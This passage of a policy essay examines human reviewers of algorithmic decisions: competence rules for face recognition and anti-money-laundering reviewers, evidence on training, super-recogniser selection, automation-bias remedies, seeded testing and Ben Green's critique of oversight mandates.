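| OSAC drafts, examiners | Forensic specialists | As for reviewers, to a higher level in court evidence | 24 months' mentoring | Competency, then proficiency | Scheduled testing | Voluntary drafts |
| FBI policy | Staff using face recognition services | As in FISWG guidance | — | — | — | Binding on staff |
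| CBP course | Staff planning to use such services | Feature analysis, difficulties, agency rules | — | — | — | Binding on staff |
| UK retrospective search | Operator, then investigator | — | — | — | — | Government description of practice |
| INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit | Police agencies | Responsible use of AI | — | Agency assesses itself | — | Voluntary |

Only the OSAC drafts clearly require reviewers to demonstrate that they can do the task, both before they start and at intervals afterwards. The anti-money laundering regulation requires an individual assessment, which could include such a demonstration. Article 26(2) requires competence without specifying how to establish it. The American agencies' rules, as GAO describes them, require reviewers to complete a course, while Article 4 does not.

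The rules with the most legal force therefore contain the least detail, and the most detailed are not binding. A European police force could combine them by adopting OSAC's levels as its definition of "necessary competence" under Article 26(2). A regulator could then compare officers' test results with a published benchmark instead of relying on the force's attendance lists. If the tests measure the right skill, this would keep officers who cannot compare faces from reviewing alerts.

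Almost none of these rules cover a reviewer's authority to overrule the score, though Article 26(2) and the data protection guidelines on meaningful review do mention authority. Training standards cannot provide it. If an analyst may not overrule the score, the bank would have to change its procedures so that she can close an alert with a recorded reason, and give her enough time to find that reason.

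## Whether training and testing make reviewers better

Many of the rules described above accept a completed course as evidence that a reviewer is competent. This makes sense only if the courses improve reviewers' decisions. In face comparison, the short courses that researchers have tested made no measurable difference.

### Face comparison courses

In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) first reviewed the materials of eleven courses. Police, passport, border and intelligence agencies in four countries ran nine of them, and a private biometrics company ran the other two. All eleven taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Fewer than half mentioned that comparing strangers' faces is difficult, and only two referred to studies of error rates.

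The researchers then tested four of the courses. Participants judged pairs of faces before and after a course. Control groups took courses on other subjects or ones already known not to work. The table shows how much more the trained groups improved than the control groups. The effect size, partial eta squared, is roughly the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in scores that this difference accounts for. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small and 0.06 is medium.

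| Course | People trained | Test | Effect size | Clear improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | Three face-matching tests | 0.00–0.02 | No |
| Half-day course | 204 staff of an Australian agency | Three face-matching tests | 0.00–0.01 | No |
| Three-day course | 32 UK police officers and staff | Studio photographs | 0.09 | Yes |
| Three-day course | Same group | Upright and upside-down faces | 0.08 | Yes |
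| Three-day course | Same group | Images like those in real cases | 0.02 | No |

The staff on the half-day course had compared faces for seven years on average, and about half had taken earlier training. Those without earlier training did not improve either. Yet 93% of the trainees believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of the control group. An agency that relied on trainee feedback would have wrongly concluded that the course worked.

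The three-day course helped with clear photographs but not with the poor-quality images that the trainees handle at work. They scored 72% on those images after training, while the untrained students in the control group scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that such images may contain too little detail for a feature-by-feature comparison. The group was small, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, but the results were 12 times more likely if the course had no effect than if it had one.

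Some of the same researchers later had more success with a much narrower course. They had found that professional examiners' ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as moles and scars, best predicted whether two photographs showed the same person. They used a short set of slides to teach novices to compare these features, which improved the novices' performance by about 6%, nearly half of the examiners' advantage over novices.

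Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, gave the slides to people comparing faces with and without a mask. Most participants read them in less than two minutes. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.8% in the trained group and fell from 72.7% to 72.1% in the control group. However, the difference between the groups' gains was not statistically significant on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance as the main one.

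Kramer (2023), in *Face matching and metacognition*, then tested the slides with 220 people, using unmasked faces, and the trained group's accuracy did not improve. The control group became worse at telling faces apart during the session while the trained group stayed about the same, so the slides may have offset some fatigue. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a recent paper, similarly reports that in past research, courses lasting hours or days brought gains of around 6% or none.

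For bank analysts, whose accuracy no published experiment seems to have measured, nobody can say whether anti-money laundering training helps.

### Selecting people instead of training them

An agency can also test people and give the work to those who are already good at it. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes how the police in New South Wales, Australia, did this. About 1,600 employees took three online face tests. Only 15 met the strict criterion of scoring at least 1.7 standard deviations above the published average on every test. When only the average of the three scores had to be that high, 54 qualified.

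People chosen for a high score usually do somewhat worse the next time, because luck contributed to the first result. The researchers therefore gave 38 of those selected another ten tests, and as a group they were still about 20% more accurate than students. On the passport lists of eight lookalikes described earlier, the strictly selected group scored 73.4%, and the wider group, which included them, scored 65.4%. Seven specialist examiners had scored 69.1%. Only 11 of the strictly selected people took part, and none was right every time.

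The gains from selection look much larger than those from short courses. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* reports that four of the force's super-recognisers averaged 95.8% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test with studio photographs, compared with 81.3% for 194 police trainees. But if fewer than one employee in 100 meets the strict criterion, a force can't put such a person beside every camera.

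Super-recognisers and trained examiners also make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared them on a 2018 test of 20 difficult pairs of faces that European forensic institutes use to check their staff. The scores below give the probability that a participant rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so guessing scores 50%.

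| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Teams in forensic laboratories | 97.4% |
| Forensic examiners working alone | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| Face recognition software | 87.6% |
| Police officers and students without experience | 76.2% |

The examiners took 8.7 hours on average and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours. The difference between their scores could easily be due to chance. But super-recognisers tended to answer "same person" and were sometimes highly confident when they were wrong, whereas no examiner made a highly confident false identification. In another test, super-recognisers did well after seeing faces for only two seconds, while examiners did no better than students with that little time. A super-recogniser therefore suits a street operation better, and an examiner is a safer choice before police apply for an arrest warrant.

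The examiners' results may come from the years they spend with mentors who correct their mistakes, which would suggest that long training works where short courses fail. The examiners may also have been unusually good with faces before they applied for the job. Towler and colleagues call for research that follows trainees over time, which could separate the two explanations. Until that research is done, the months of mentoring in the OSAC drafts are a reasonable precaution, but little direct evidence supports them.

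### Measures against automation bias

A talented reviewer may still defer to the software, so researchers have also tried to change how people respond to its advice.

**Warnings.** In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people select job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who had read that the system could make errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly than those given only general information. Participants who checked more also chose better applicants, although they may simply have been more conscientious. In an earlier flight simulation, participants who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

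In several experiments on industrial process control, people who had seen the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. This doesn't show that their judgment improved, since someone who distrusts every alert also relies less on the system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an older paper on doctors' software, concluded that exposure to failures, training and prompts had so far had little success. In some studies, people opened the information that contradicted the system and still followed its advice. Opening a customer's file therefore doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't take in what it contains.

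**Judging first.** The evidence for having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's advice is more consistent. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three invented criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. The wrong verdict reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before giving their own. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment on food in which people who judged first followed wrong advice less often, although the bias did not disappear.

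It is harder to have reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the system's conclusion with alerts than with court cases, because an alert already shows that the system flagged something. A bank can hide the risk score, and reviewers can infer little from the alert alone because most alerts are false. Reviewers who receive a face match know that the system judged two images to show the same person, so a police force would have to mix in pairs the system rejected to conceal that judgment.

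**Arguing both sides.** Recchia and colleagues had a language model argue for both possible answers to difficult questions before participants discussed the questions with it. This improved people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. A bank could similarly show analysts the most plausible innocent explanation beside the red flags. It would then have to measure whether analysts also dismissed more genuine cases.

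To hide irrelevant information from reviewers, a police force could let them compare the photographs before showing them the rest of the file. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* lists information that might sway people who compare faces, such as the severity of the crime, the suspect's earlier crimes and a colleague's opinion. Similar information has influenced forensic scientists, and in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment a supposed criminal history affected participants' choice of lookalike. In a bank, it is harder to tell which facts are irrelevant. For example, an analyst needs to know that a customer runs a café to judge his cash deposits.

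**Accountability.** In another flight simulation, people whom researchers held responsible for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, telling participants that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more. The consequences people face and what they must answer for probably matter more than a reminder that they are responsible. In the Robodebt scheme, staff answered for the number of notices they processed. To hold reviewers accountable for accuracy, an employer must know which of their decisions were right.

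Most of these experiments, too, used students or online workers rather than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to it than the general public, though cadets differ from the public in more than their training.

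However, wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good system's would be, but the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

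### Seeded testing

Airports test their X-ray screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictitious weapons into the X-ray images at unpredictable moments. The screener learns immediately whether she caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends the method for keeping overseers attentive but gives no figures on how much screeners improve.

Banks and police forces could likewise place alerts with known answers in the live queue. Suppose a police force seeds its retrospective face searches with 200 false alerts over several months, and the reviewers wrongly confirm 60 of them. The estimated error rate is 30%. Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives the range of plausible true rates:

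[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is about 24% to 37%. If the live queue contains 800 false alerts a year and reviewers treat them like the seeded ones, they will wrongly confirm alerts on about 190 to 290 people a year.

The sample is large enough to judge the unit but not its individual members. If ten reviewers shared the 200 alerts equally, one who wrongly confirmed six of her 20 alerts would also have an error rate of 30%, but the confidence interval would run from about 15% to 52%. A manager who disciplined her and praised a colleague with four errors would mostly be responding to chance.

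The force also needs seeded alerts that are correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose the reviewers confirm 90 of 100 true matches, a hit rate of 90%. With a false alarm rate of 30%, their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.81 and their criterion about −0.38. They can tell faces apart fairly well, but they say "yes" too readily if a wrongful arrest is the main concern. Hiding the software's verdict might reduce that tendency, which another course on facial anatomy would not address.

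Seeding also raises the share of false alerts in the queue. A reviewer who normally sees one in every 100 alerts may become more watchful during the test, so her usual error rate could be higher than the measured one. The extra practice is useful, but the benefit may fade when the seeding stops.

A seeded alert must never lead to real action. If an analyst escalates an alert about an invented customer, the software has to withdraw the case before the bank sends a report to the financial intelligence unit (FIU). A message asking colleagues to ignore the test would be too risky, given what happened in Baltimore County after the safety team cancelled a real alert. Seeding is most awkward in live facial recognition, because a false alert needs a real passer-by. Police forces already send their own staff past the cameras to count missed alerts. They could also put photographs of people who look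 like those staff on a test watchlist to trigger false alerts.

### Why an override rate is not enough

Organisations without known answers sometimes look at the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. It depends on three things:

override rate = w × h + (1 − w) × f

In this formula, w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of right ones she overrides. Very different reviewers can produce the same rate, as the table shows for two who each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

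| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden, of 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in the final decisions | 20 | 180 |

A very low disagreement rate is ambiguous too. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. The officials may have been rubber-stamping the ratings, or they may have been right to leave them alone, because a prisoner with an 18% chance of reoffending may still be much more dangerous than the average prisoner.

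Seeded alerts solve the problem because they measure h and f directly. Where seeding is impractical, an organisation can have independent staff re-examine past cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system. Auditors who read only the overrides would miss the errors that the reviewer let through.

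### Green's argument against oversight rules

Such tests may find that reviewers can't do what the law expects of them. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that this is a general problem. His argument has three steps:

1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that the rules assign to them.
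2. Governments can nevertheless point to the human overseer when they defend a flawed or controversial system.
3. The rules therefore legitimise systems that governments ought to repair or abandon, and they help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, argued that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. This is a reason to doubt that people can do the checking well. The experiments on face matching and mammograms support her point in cases where the reviewer and the software judge the same evidence.

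Reviewers do catch some errors, so "cannot" is too strong. On the most favourable assumption, officers in the London trials stopped about half of the false alerts, and staff who reviewed airline passenger matches dropped about four in five. Forensic laboratory teams did better still. The evidence supports the narrower premise that reviewers often miss errors and that testing is needed to find out how many.

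Courts have sometimes reasoned that human oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. The officer's check reassured the lower court in *Bridges*, and human review helped persuade the CJEU to uphold the passenger data directive. According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to catch its unsafe treatment recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to do so.

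Having a human reviewer does not automatically reassure a court. The Court of Appeal found the officer's check in *Bridges* insufficient, and the CJEU attached strict conditions to its approval. The presence of reviewers alone is much less likely to reassure a court or regulator that asks for evidence about them.

Whether the rules do more harm than good depends on what would happen without them. If a police force would use the software anyway, a review that stops half of the mistaken arrests is an improvement. If the force could adopt the software only because the law treats the review as a safeguard, the rule has contributed to the mistaken arrests that remain. A review that halves the harm from each system reduces total harm unless it also at least doubles the number of systems in use. Nobody appears to have measured how much the rules increase adoption, so Green's conclusion is plausible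 for some systems but unproven as a general rule.

His concern about responsibility does not depend on this calculation. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such an overseer a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. A force that gives its officers too little time per alert can shift the blame onto them.

### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

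Lawmakers often expect human reviewers to catch discriminatory outputs. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 professionals in a 2025 study of recruitment and lending, which the EDPS summarises. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that correction, and some received none. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

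Reviewers can also add racial bias. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants followed an algorithm more readily when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. This resembles the selective adherence among Dutch police officers.

Even a fair-minded reviewer may be unable to see discrimination in a single case. Suppose a bank's software flags 3% of customers with foreign surnames but only 1% of other customers who behave the same way. Every alert may list a real and slightly odd transaction, so an analyst who sees one alert at a time has no reason to suspect anything. Training cannot help the analyst find the pattern in an individual file. The bank itself has to compare the two groups, which would make the difference obvious.

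### Three replies to Green

One reply to Bainbridge's objection is to change the reviewer's task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of overseers' work a critical but overlooked part of oversight. The objection is strongest when the reviewer has to repeat the machine's calculation, and much weaker when the reviewer checks something else, such as whether the suspect was in another city at the time of the theft. Changing the task helps less with a predictive score, because the reviewer often has no independent fact that would prove the prediction wrong.

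Another option is to demand proof before a system goes live. A force could test its software and reviewers together on seeded cases and publish the result. Suppose the law allowed deployment only if reviewers wrongly confirmed fewer than 10% of false alerts. With 200 seeded false alerts, they could wrongly confirm at most 11 if the whole 95% interval had to lie below that limit. The unit with 60 errors would clearly fail. Such a rule would meet Green's objection, since having a reviewer would no longer be enough to justify deployment. But people may be more careful in a trial than in their third year on the job, so the force would have to repeat the test. The EDPS also wants standard measures of how well oversight performs.

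Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice, produce evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain approval after a public review. The EDPS takes a similar position but treats institutional oversight as an addition to human review. It warns that relying on reviewers as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and says that systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned.

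The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes building distrust of overseers into institutions. Organisations would have to justify their systems in writing, rotate overseers, have several people decide together, keep each body's mandate narrow, accept challenges in court, and disclose how well the oversight performs in tests. The EDPS cautions that this might fail where an organisation's norms are biased, because people who share a prejudice can easily agree on a discriminatory decision.

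Institutions are better placed than individual reviewers to find discrimination, compare error rates and stop a bad purchase. But they work too slowly to decide a single case, such as whether the man in front of an officer is the one on a face recognition watchlist.
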